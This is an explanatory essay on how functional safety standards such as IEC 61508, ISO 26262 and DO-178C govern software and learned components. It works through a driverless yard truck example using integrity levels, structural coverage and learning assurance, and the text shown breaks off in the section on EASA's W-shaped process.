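# How safety standards shape the engineering of AI-enabled systems, and how well they cover system-level and probabilistic risks

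## What safety standards ask of engineers

A safety standard sets out how engineers should specify, build, test and maintain equipment that could injure people if it went wrong. Aviation, rail, car manufacture, medical devices and chemical processing all have their own standards, many of which share a common model. That model developed when engineers wrote every line of a safety program themselves and could name the requirement behind it. It is poorly suited to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, and to accidents caused by interactions between systems that are each working as intended.

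A driverless vehicle must detect obstacles and brake before it reaches them. In a conventional design, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and a short program applies the brakes when that distance falls below a limit. In a newer design, a camera replaces the scanner, and a neural network classifies each image as showing a person ahead or a clear path. Whether the vehicle is a truck in a fenced factory yard or a car in city traffic, the manufacturer has to take certain steps, and show that it took them, before anyone relies on the brakes.

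### Standards, regulations and certificates

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish many of these standards. Their committees consist of experts from national bodies, many of whom work for manufacturers or certification firms. IEC subcommittee 65A is responsible for IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, on which several sector standards are based. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* describes how Britain contributes through a committee of BSI, its national standards body, and how an industry group nominates members to that committee. The firms that have to follow the standard therefore help to write it, which brings in expertise and, arguably, self-interest.

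A standard has no legal force of its own. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the general part of IEC 61508, describes IEC publications as "recommendations for international use". A regulation is a rule that a government or its agency issues and can enforce. A law may name a standard, but more often the regulator states a required result and accepts a standard as a means of compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, accepts DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, but lets applicants propose another route. In the European Union, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the consultancy Gofore,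 although developers of complex safety software use it widely.

A certificate records the finding of an authority or authorised body that one product or process meets the applicable requirements. The IEC does not issue certificates itself but leaves this to independent certification bodies. A certificate for a brake controller covers only that controller under stated conditions, so the vehicle's manufacturer still has to show that the vehicle is safe.

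Safety standards change slowly. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, two years before the image-recognition result that set off the present wave of neural networks. Voting on the text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027.

Safety standards contain two kinds of requirements. A prescriptive requirement specifies the steps, techniques or design features that a developer must use, e.g. that tests of the braking program must exercise every branch in its code (a measure of structural coverage). A goal-based requirement specifies the result, e.g. that the vehicle stops short of a pedestrian with a stated reliability, and leaves the developer to choose and justify the means. Most standards mix the two. IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025), on software, contains a binding annex on selecting techniques and measures,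 but under the general part, developers conform by demonstrating that they have met the relevant requirements and, through them, the objective of each clause.

### The safety lifecycle

IEC 61508 organises the work as a safety lifecycle, a sequence of phases from initial concept to decommissioning. Other standards divide the phases differently but follow much the same order.

Engineers begin with hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. For the braking vehicle, the obvious hazard is failing to stop for a person. A less obvious one is braking hard for no reason, which may cause the vehicle behind to run into it. The engineers then estimate the risk of each hazard from how often harm would occur and how severe it would be. They compare this with the level of risk that society will tolerate. The National Academies'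 *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts, stresses that the tolerable level cannot be calculated. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on it, and it depends on context. For example, people tolerate a higher risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying passengers. In this vocabulary, "safe" means that the risk is below the tolerable level, not that it is zero.

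Where the risk is too high, engineers reduce it in a set order of preference. They first make the design inherently safer, for example with a slower vehicle or a layout that keeps people out of its path. They then add guards and protective devices, and lastly warnings to users. Automatic braking is a protective device that performs what the standards call a *safety function*, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. *Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly.

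Engineers must then turn the analysis into a requirement that a designer can build to. Suppose the yard truck travels at 5 metres per second and can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is v²/2a, or 2.5 metres. If the scanner, program and brake actuator together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the truck covers another metre before it starts to slow. The program must therefore act while the obstacle is at least 3.5 metres away, and a cautious engineer would specify 4 metres. In the conventional design, this requirement becomes one comparison in the code, and the engineer can document how the requirement links to that comparison and to the tests that check it (traceability).

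After each design step, verification checks that the output meets the requirements for that step. For example, a reviewer confirms that the code compares the distance with 4 metres rather than 4 feet. Validation checks that the finished system meets the safety requirements where it will work, with real brakes on a wet yard. People with some independence from the developers also assess and audit the work. After release, the operator maintains the vehicle and records failures and near misses. After any modification, the engineers return to the earlier phases that it affects.

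Engineers often draw this process as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm and the matching tests up the right. The National Academies note that an error found during requirements analysis costs far less to fix than one found late. But the process also depends on someone being able to write the requirement before anyone builds the part. That is easy for "brake when the scanner reads less than 4 metres", but nobody has managed to write a complete specification for "recognise a person" that covers every posture, garment and kind of weather.

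### Random and systematic failure

Hardware wears out, as when a brake valve sticks or a solder joint cracks. These failures are called random because nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but data on many similar parts give a usable failure rate. Engineers limit random failures with better parts, regular inspection and redundancy. Redundancy helps because two valves rarely stick at the same time.

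A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the specification, design or code, and it happens whenever the same conditions occur. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. Suppose the scanner returns zero when an object is too close to measure, and the programmer took zero to mean "nothing there". The truck will drive into anyone standing right in front of it. A second computer running the same program gives no protection, because it makes the same mistake.

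Software has only systematic failures. (A stray particle that flips a bit in memory can corrupt a running program, but that is a failure of hardware.) Seen from outside, however, software failures look random, because the inputs that trigger them arrive at irregular times. Let F be the set of situations in which the program fails, and p(x) the probability that the next demand on it presents situation x. Then:

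P(failure on demand) = Σ p(x), summed over every x in F.

The code determines F, but p depends on the surroundings, so moving the truck to a busier yard can make it more dangerous even if the program doesn't change.

The formula defines the failure probability of software but does not help anyone measure it, because developers do not know F (if they did, they would correct it). IEC's draft acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets developers claim the numerical target for a safety function if they have met all the requirements of the standard, which rest on industrial experience and judgement. The number for software is therefore closer to a convention, whereas the number for hardware comes largely from data. How far testing could replace that convention with evidence is disputed.

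### Integrity levels

Safety standards grade functions by integrity level because not all functions need the same engineering effort. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each tied to a range for the likelihood of dangerous failure. It sets one group of ranges for "low demand" functions, which have to act no more than once a year, and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

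| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on each demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The bottom of the table is also the limit of what a developer may claim for a single electronic system. IEC's draft justifies this limit as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

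Suppose that in the fenced yard a person steps into the truck's path 0.1 times a year, i.e. once in ten years, and that the tolerable accident rate is 5 in 100,000 a year. If every failure to brake leads to an accident, the highest permissible probability of failure on demand is the tolerable rate divided by the demand rate:

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

That falls within SIL 3. Often only some failures lead to the harm, and the calculation then needs another step. *Answers to Examples*, an appendix to a handbook on safety-critical systems, works through a case in which one failure in ten is fatal. The tolerable rate of death is 1 in 100,000 a year, so the tolerable rate of failure is ten times higher, 1 in 10,000 a year. Demands arise 0.05 times a year. Dividing the tolerable failure rate by the demand rate gives 2 failures per 1,000 demands, which is SIL 2.

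The result can be no more accurate than the estimates that go into it. In the yard example, the required level drops to SIL 2 if people step in front of the truck once in twenty years instead of once in ten, and rises to SIL 4 if they do so once a year. IEC 61508 does not require a particular method for choosing the level, and IEC's Part 5 (2010) offers both quantitative and qualitative methods to suit different sectors and circumstances.

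Carmakers work under ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508, and assign each hazardous event an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. They rate the event for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause harm) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avert the harm). Only the worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. Loss of braking on all four wheels is a standard example of ASIL D. Taking the driver out of a vehicle removes the person most likely to avert a crash, so a braking fault may call for a higher level than it would with a driver.

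Aircraft engineers start from how severely a failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. They assign Design Assurance Level (DAL) A to a function whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E to one whose failure would have no effect on safety. The three scales do not convert directly because a SIL specifies how much risk reduction a function must deliver, whereas an ASIL or a DAL grades the danger if the function fails.

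### Where learned components enter

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. To build one for the braking vehicle, developers collect images, label those that contain a person, and run an algorithm that adjusts millions of numerical parameters to reduce a measure of error on those images. The National Academies point out that the error rarely reaches zero even on those images, and that zero error would guarantee nothing about new images after deployment. Engineers also cannot read the parameters to find the situations that the training missed.

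Once training ends and the parameters are fixed, the network's mistakes are systematic in the sense given above, because the same input generally leads to the same wrong output. Developers can't correct these mistakes in the usual way, since no line of code contains the error. They have to add data and retrain, which may alter the network's behaviour on images it used to classify correctly.

The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, while safety standards address failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, since the first figure counts errors per image and the second counts dangerous failures per hour, and a vehicle sees the same pedestrian in many successive images. Still, a network that missed the person on 5 percent of demands in the yard example would cause 0.005 accidents a year, a hundred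 times the tolerable rate.

Not every use of AI puts a network in charge of the brakes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report with the number TR 5469, distinguishes three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, as when the network itself detects the person and triggers the brakes.
- AI in equipment that conventional safety functions guard, as when a network steers the truck while the laser scanner and its short program can still stop it.
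- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions, as when a model drafts the braking code or proposes tests for it.

The report also grades usage from A to D according to the influence of the AI on the safety function. Level A covers AI within the safety-related system, level B covers AI that developers use only to build that system, and level D covers AI kept separate enough that it cannot affect the safety function. Level C covers AI with indirect influence, which is easy to underrate. A network that steers the truck closer to people does not alter the braking program, but it increases how many times a year the program has to act, and the yard calculation shows how quickly that can change the safety level required of the program.

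ISO/IEC observes that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some forbid it. The third edition of IEC 61508, published as a draft in 2025, begins to address AI. The draft applies in full to AI that developers can build and review under existing standards ("class I"). For "class II", it adds the requirements of another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover "class III" algorithms, although its integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs them. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives examples of application, and the comment period on the committee draft of that part closed only in April 2026.

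There are five competing views on what standards should do next. One is that they should keep prescribing how developers build each component, and allow only components that meet those rules to perform critical functions. Another is that they should add rules for the data, training and testing of learned components. Supporters of the safety case want developers to argue in writing, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many engineers doubt that anyone can fully assure a neural network, and would surround it with conventional safeguards that take over when it errs. Others think the greater danger lies in how components, people and neighbouring systems interact, and would start the analysis with those interactions.

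## The case for prescribing how each component is built

Supporters of prescriptive component standards argue that testing cannot practically confirm the very low failure rates that some systems require. Testers can measure how often a program fails by running it on random inputs, provided that each kind of input turns up as often in the tests as in service. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, puts the lowest failure rate this method can practically measure at about one in 10,000 demands. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be far rarer, on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and showing that by testing could take 114,000 years.

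Engineers once hoped to get around the limit with redundancy, by having several teams write the same program, but experiments showed that the versions do not fail independently. If they did, three versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together only once in a billion. Developers had largely given up on this approach by the time Rushby was writing.

The remaining option is to find and remove errors. Software has only systematic failures, so a program without errors never fails. A regulator cannot check a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but can check whether the developer wrote the requirements down, whether a second person reviewed the code and which branches the tests exercised. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes ISO 26262 as based on the principle that adequate rigour in development can reduce the remaining risk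 of software failure to an acceptable level. The standard requires more rigour where failure is more dangerous, so a car radio needs less than a brake controller.

Fixed rules also make it harder for a company to fool itself. A team behind schedule can easily come up with reasons why a missing test doesn't matter. If the standard requires the test, an assessor will notice the gap without judging those reasons.

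### DO-178C from level E to level A

DO-178C is the best-known example of this approach. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, published the first version in 1982. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), revision B rewrote the guidance in 1992, and revision C, completed in 2011, mostly corrected and clarified it. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), applicants should satisfy every objective for their software's level and produce records showing that they have done so.

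| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| E | No effect on safety | No objectives |
| D | Minor | High-level requirements, tests against them, control of versions |
| C | Major | Low-level requirements, a documented architecture, tests that execute every statement |
| B | Hazardous | Tests that take every decision both ways, more independent checks |
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage, still more independent checks |

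Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 62 objectives at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. The largest increase is between levels D and C, which had 28 and 57 objectives in the previous revision, according to Rushby. From level C up, developers have to document the software's internal design as well as its outward behaviour. The total hardly changes between B and A, but the number of objectives that need independence rises from 21 to 33. Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work, since a person who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when reviewing the code.

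Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the yard truck, a system requirement might state that the vehicle stops before it reaches a person. A high-level software requirement then calls for full braking when the scanner reads less than 4 metres, and a low-level requirement names the variable and the comparison. One line of code implements the comparison, and at least one test checks it. Engineers follow these links forward to find requirements the developers forgot, and backward to find anything the program does that nobody asked for. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. If a programmer added a shortcut that disables the brakes while a maintenance laptop is connected, tests based on the requirements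 might never trigger it, but an engineer tracing the code backward would find that no requirement called for it.

DO-178C is less prescriptive than its reputation suggests. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart of the FAA's circular, describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met. Developers may choose the programming language and design method. But a few objectives do prescribe the method, most obviously those that specify the required test coverage.

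### Technique tables for industry and cars

IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262 Part 6 go further and list techniques by name. Their tables have a row for each technique and a column for each integrity level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces a table of ways to handle errors in a car's software. In that table, two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means the standard makes no recommendation for or against.

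| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Salay and Czarnecki count 83 such methods in Part 6, ranging from coding guidelines to ways of deriving test cases. IEC 61508-3 has similar tables, but its scale includes a fourth grade, "not recommended", so its committee can advise against a technique instead of only declining to recommend it. Both standards let developers depart from the tables if they record a good reason, although in practice an assessor has to accept that reason.

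An annex to IEC 61508-3 also partly explains what the techniques are for, by relating them to properties the software should have, such as correctness with respect to its specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. This helps a developer who wants to replace one technique with another. The third edition keeps the graded tables. According to the draft's scope, published in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, techniques are graded against "systematic capability", the level of confidence that an element is free enough of design errors for a given SIL. IEC (2026) lists other changes, including new requirements on regression testing (repeating old tests after a modification) and a single table of traceability requirements.

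### How the rules shape a design

Meeting these rules takes more work as code gets longer and more complex, so engineers design their systems to keep critical code short. Coding standards such as MISRA C restrict the language itself. They discourage recursion and allocating memory while the program runs, because both make it hard to predict how much memory and time the program will need. ISO 26262 limits the size of components and discourages using one variable name for several purposes. Programmers who follow such rules give up some convenience and speed to make the code easier to read and analyse.

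Partitioning keeps unrelated software apart. If the truck's dashboard display and its braking program share a processor, a fault in the display could overwrite the brake program's memory or take up its processing time. The developer must either build the display to the same level as the brakes or prove that it can't interfere with them. An annex in IEC's draft of Part 3 covers the second option, including separation in memory ("spatial independence") and in time ("temporal independence"). A good partition can allow developers to build most of a vehicle's code to a lower integrity level.

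Engineers can also split a single function between two components. Rushby cites the aircraft guidelines ARP 4754, under which a complex channel at level C and a simple monitor at level A can together provide a level A function, as long as whatever coordinates them is also level A. Similarly, ISO 26262 allows an ASIL D requirement to become two ASIL B requirements if two sufficiently independent elements each satisfy the original requirement. The weak point is independence, because two brake channels that share a power supply, or whose designers made the same wrong assumption about wet tarmac, may fail together.

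These effects on design arguably matter more than the paperwork. A developer who has to justify every line of code at level A will try hard to write few lines, and a short program is easier to get right whether or not anyone audits it.

### Structural coverage and neural networks

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the most demanding coverage measure in common use. DO-178C requires it only at level A, and IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262 highly recommend it only at their top level. A *condition* is a single true-or-false input, such as "obstacle detected". A *decision* is the whole expression that combines the conditions. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

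Suppose that the truck's program has this rule:

brake if (obstacle and speed above limit) or driver command

Three conditions give eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Obstacle | Speed above limit | Driver command | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in speed, and tests 3 and 4 only in the driver's command. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Ten conditions can therefore need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

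Weaker measures would miss some mistakes. Test 1 alone executes the statement that applies the brakes, and tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both ways, which is all that level B requires. If the programmer forgot about speed and wrote "brake if obstacle or driver command", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would expose the error because the truck would brake when it should not. If the programmer had left out the driver's command instead, test 4 would have exposed the error.

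Engineers are supposed to derive the tests from the requirements, then measure coverage. A gap in coverage points to a missing test, a missing requirement or unnecessary code. But coverage can't reveal missing code. If neither the requirements nor the program cover the scanner's zero reading at very close range, the tests can achieve full MC/DC and the truck will still drive into the person.

Coverage gives engineers almost no information about a neural network. The program that runs a typical image classifier is a short set of loops. For each artificial neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. It runs the same instructions for every image. Even if the function has a branch, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero, a single image will normally exercise both paths across the network's neurons. Bezzecchi, Fabre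 and Cofer conclude in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100 percent coverage.

Structural coverage measures code, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are data. If someone replaced half the weights with random numbers, the truck would probably stop recognising people, but the coverage report would look the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out that engineers also can't trace the weights to particular requirements, because they can't interpret them. The rule against code without a requirement loses its meaning too, because no single weight has a purpose that an engineer could state.

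### ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 applied to machine learning

Salay and co-authors examined how much of ISO 26262 Part 6 would still apply if a developer used machine learning. Their 2017 analysis covered 75 techniques, and they sorted the 34 that apply to individual software units into three groups. Some apply unchanged, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range, because the tester need not know what is inside the unit. Others need adapting, such as walk-throughs, in which engineers read the code together, because nobody can read a network's weights that way. The rest apply only to written code, like the rule on reusing variable names.

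Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, write that Salay and co-authors found about 70 percent of the highly recommended unit-level techniques usable directly or after adaptation. They also note the result's main limitation, that Salay and co-authors did not measure how well those techniques would find the faults peculiar to machine learning. In boundary testing, for example, a tester can feed a network an entirely black image and an entirely white one, but this reveals little about whether the network will recognise a person crouching behind a pallet.

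The 2018 study asked a narrower question and gave a more pessimistic answer. Salay and Czarnecki considered two obstacles separately: a function that nobody can fully specify, and an implementation that nobody can interpret. For each ASIL a, they calculated a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

C(m) is 1 if method m still works in spite of the obstacle and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it recommends it. Averaged over the four levels, the scores were as follows:

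| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Most verification depends on reading the implementation, but testing hardly does. A network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so a method is useful only if it works despite both. The combined score can therefore be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores measure whether a method applies, not how many faults it finds, and the authors assigned C(m) by their own judgement. Even so, a developer who followed Part 6 for such a network would lose about three quarters or more of the recommended verification effort.

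Supporters of prescriptive rules can reply that a network nobody can verify should not control the brakes. This is a good answer for the fenced yard, where a laser scanner and a short program will stop the truck. City driving is harder because a car has to distinguish a pedestrian waiting to cross from one chatting at the kerb, and Salay and colleagues argue that functions of this kind may be impossible to specify completely. If so, prohibiting learned components means going without these functions. They proposed requiring conventional programming wherever engineers can fully specify a function, and allowing machine learning elsewhere with partial specifications. For example, a rule that no pedestrian is more than 9 feet tall would filter out some false detections. They advised against "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, because these have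 no separate components to examine.

IEC 61508 appears to be stricter, and Radlak and colleagues state that it explicitly recommends against AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) locates the advice in Part 3, which marks AI as not recommended at SIL 2 and above because it may make the software harder to understand, predict and verify. However, the entry covers only AI used to correct faults, and *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard is neutral at SIL 1. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) connects the entry with dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. IEC 61508 also discourages dynamic reconfiguration from SIL 2 upward.

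Part 7 of the same edition even presents AI favourably as a way to forecast and correct faults, because its rules "might be derived directly from the specifications". That describes an expert system built from written rules, not a network trained on images. The 2010 edition therefore contains no considered judgement on modern neural networks. They are kept out of critical functions mainly because the rest of the standard requires a complete specification and a verifiable design.

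The rules have changed since Salay and co-authors wrote, but mostly outside the software parts. The current edition of Part 6 is ISO (2018), which the organisation reviewed and confirmed in 2024. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, the certification company UL expects the next edition in 2027, with Part 6 tailored to machine learning and guidelines on handling training data. Meanwhile, carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a model that estimates battery charge. The developers first decide which parts ISO 26262 can still govern, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models. In industry, the third edition of IEC 61508 replaces blanket advice with its three classes of AI.

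Aviation has begun at the low end of its software criticality scale. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, trained a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, and the FAA agreed to a means of compliance for it at level D. Level D was a sensible place to start because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. DO-178C also requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage at that level, so the objectives that suit a network worst don't apply. The European regulator, EASA, will not at first accept learned components at level A or B. The first release of ED-324, an industry standard, covers only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, while Zietsman gives a target of December 2026. The standard relies on learning assurance, which replaces checks on code with checks on data and training.

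### Evidence that prescribed processes work

The accident record is the best evidence for DO-178. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been blamed on a failure of software developed and certified under the standard. Airliners have depended heavily on software for decades, so this is an impressive result that few other approaches to software safety can match.

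The record does not count failures in which software correctly implemented a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software pushed the nose down largely as its requirements specified. Rushby considers wrong requirements the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. Defenders of DO-178C can fairly answer that it was never meant to catch such errors. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and found that it relies on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. But if the standard is excused from blame for the crashes on those grounds, it cannot be credited with the safety of the whole aircraft. The record supports only the claim that prescribed work is good at making code match its requirements.

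It is also hard to know how much of the record is due to DO-178. Airliners have backup systems and trained pilots, and investigators study their accidents and incidents closely. Manufacturers that follow the standard also reuse designs with long service histories. Any of these could hide or prevent software failures, and there is no comparable fleet built without the standard to use as a control group.

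It is even less certain that the higher levels produce fewer defects than the lower ones. Rushby asks why the eight objectives that separate level B from level C in DO-178B should cut the probability of failure from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. He asks the same of MC/DC, the only addition at level A, which supposedly cuts it to 10⁻⁹. MC/DC tests are based on the structure of the logic, not the frequency of real inputs, so passing them gives no direct estimate of a failure rate. Rushby thinks it reasonable that more objectives should increase confidence in the code, but he notes that some researchers disagree and that some standards impose objectives with little evidence that they work. The case for the levels still rests mostly on engineering judgement. A convincing study would compare the defects that independent analysts find in similar programs built to different levels.

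Holloway and Graydon had a related difficulty discerning the *warrants* in DO-178C, i.e. the reasons why a given piece of evidence should support a given conclusion. This matters little to a developer who just follows the document, but a lot to anyone who wants to replace an objective that does not suit neural networks, because it is hard to design an equivalent of MC/DC without knowing exactly what MC/DC contributes.

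Rushby takes up an idea from Bev Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, that would give the process a clearer link to probability. Assessors should judge how likely it is that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long it operates. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure probability, so:

P(failure on demand) = P(failure on demand, if imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect)

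Reviews, traceability and coverage all give reasons to think that no errors remain, so under this formula they lower the estimated probability of failure. The formula does not specify how much each one lowers it, and an assessor still has to put a number on P(imperfect). But it explains why a process aimed at correctness could justify a claim about reliability.

The same formula shows why the argument fails for most learned components. A classifier that got some of its test images wrong is known to be imperfect, so P(imperfect) is 1 and the bound is useless. Prescriptive standards assume that enough work can remove every error, which is plausible for a short program but unrealistic for a network that recognises people.

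### Code written by AI models

A language model that writes a braking program is a neural network, but its output is ordinary code. Engineers can read that code, trace each line to a requirement and measure its test coverage. The prescriptive approach therefore suits AI-written code much better than it suits a neural network inside the vehicle.

The standards have long dealt with tools that write or check code. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The companion document DO-330 sets out how. A tool that could introduce an error into level A software must be developed about as rigorously as that software. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 similarly set stricter requirements for a tool if it could cause a dangerous error that later steps would miss. The third edition of IEC 61508-3 expands these rules into a new binding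 annex on tools. According to ISO (2026), a twelve-week ballot on the draft of ISO 26262 Part 8, which covers confidence in software tools, opened on 14 October 2026.

A present-day language model probably could not qualify as a code generator at the top level. Its developers can't trace its weights to requirements, and the same prompt may produce different programs on different days. Qualification would also be hard to maintain. Under DO-330, as Zietsman describes it, a developer may reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged setting, but must show that any new setting is equivalent and must requalify a changed tool as far as an impact analysis shows to be necessary. A company that rents access to a model updated every few months by its supplier would have to repeat that analysis after each update.

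The practical route in 2026 is to leave the model unqualified and verify everything it writes. The applicant treats the model's code like an untrusted programmer's and carries out all the reviews, tests and tracing required at the software's level. Using the model saves time on writing but does not reduce this verification work, which is much of the cost at level A.

Developers will also want to use AI for verification, but the check may then not be independent. If one model writes both the braking code and its tests, it may misread "less than 4 metres" the same way twice, and the faulty code will pass. DO-178C addresses this risk among people by having someone other than the author do the check. The document, published in 2011, does not settle whether a second run of the same model, or a different model trained on much the same data, counts as someone else. Even independently written programs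 have a long history of correlated failures, which is a reason for caution. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project for the first part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 that will set requirements for using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. In the meantime, each applicant has to settle the question with an assessor.

Formal verification may avoid the problem by using a program to check a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, because the proof checker does not share the language model's misunderstandings. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that accepting AI-written code with minimal review ("vibe coding") offers no path to certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. They built a pipeline called FORGE to produce the evidence that certification requires. A language model writes a Java program, and FORGE extracts formal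 models from it for three verification tools to check. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into instructions for the language model's next attempt.

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on the control software of a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. All 15 runs, five on each system, produced fully verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. When the model received compiler errors but not verification results, every run still failed the checks, so the improvement came from the verification feedback, not just from repeated attempts.

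The programs were small, between about 220 and 618 lines, although critical code is often short by design. More seriously, the tools prove properties of the extracted models, not of the Java itself, so if the extraction step makes a mistake, the proof may be about a slightly different program. An applicant who wanted to rely on the proofs instead of reviewing the code would therefore have to qualify the pipeline. This is more realistic than qualifying the language model, because the pipeline is conventional software. Wei and colleagues also had to write the structured requirements themselves, from 23 for the simplest robot to 81 for the most complex. FORGE checks the code against those requirements, so it would verify a program built to the wrong ones.

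## The case for prescribing how learned components are trained and tested

Under the component standards, developers can get software approved without measuring its failure rate if they follow the prescribed steps and keep the records. Supporters of learning assurance think neural networks can be approved the same way if the steps extend to data and training. They want engineers to set requirements for the data, review it, trace it to its source and keep it under version control, much as they do with code.

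This is plausible because an assessor can look for the causes of many of a network's mistakes. If the truck's camera system misses people in hooded raincoats, the training images may include too few raincoats, or the annotators may have labelled them as tarpaulins. An assessor who cannot interpret the network's weights can still count the images that show raincoats and check a sample of the labels. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

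EASA set out the most detailed version of this approach in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA uses concept papers to tell applicants what it expects before it makes formal rules. The paper defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must reach a specified level of performance, work on data it has not seen before (generalisation) and tolerate disturbances such as sensor noise (robustness).

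### The W-shaped process

EASA worked out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) explains how they adapted the V of conventional engineering into a W. In the first half of the W, developers prepare the data, train the network and test it on their own computers. In the second half, they install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again. At the two outer ends, engineers still use conventional system engineering to write the system's requirements and check the finished system against them.

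EASA has no say over trucks in factory yards, but the steps would be much the same for one that recognises people by camera.

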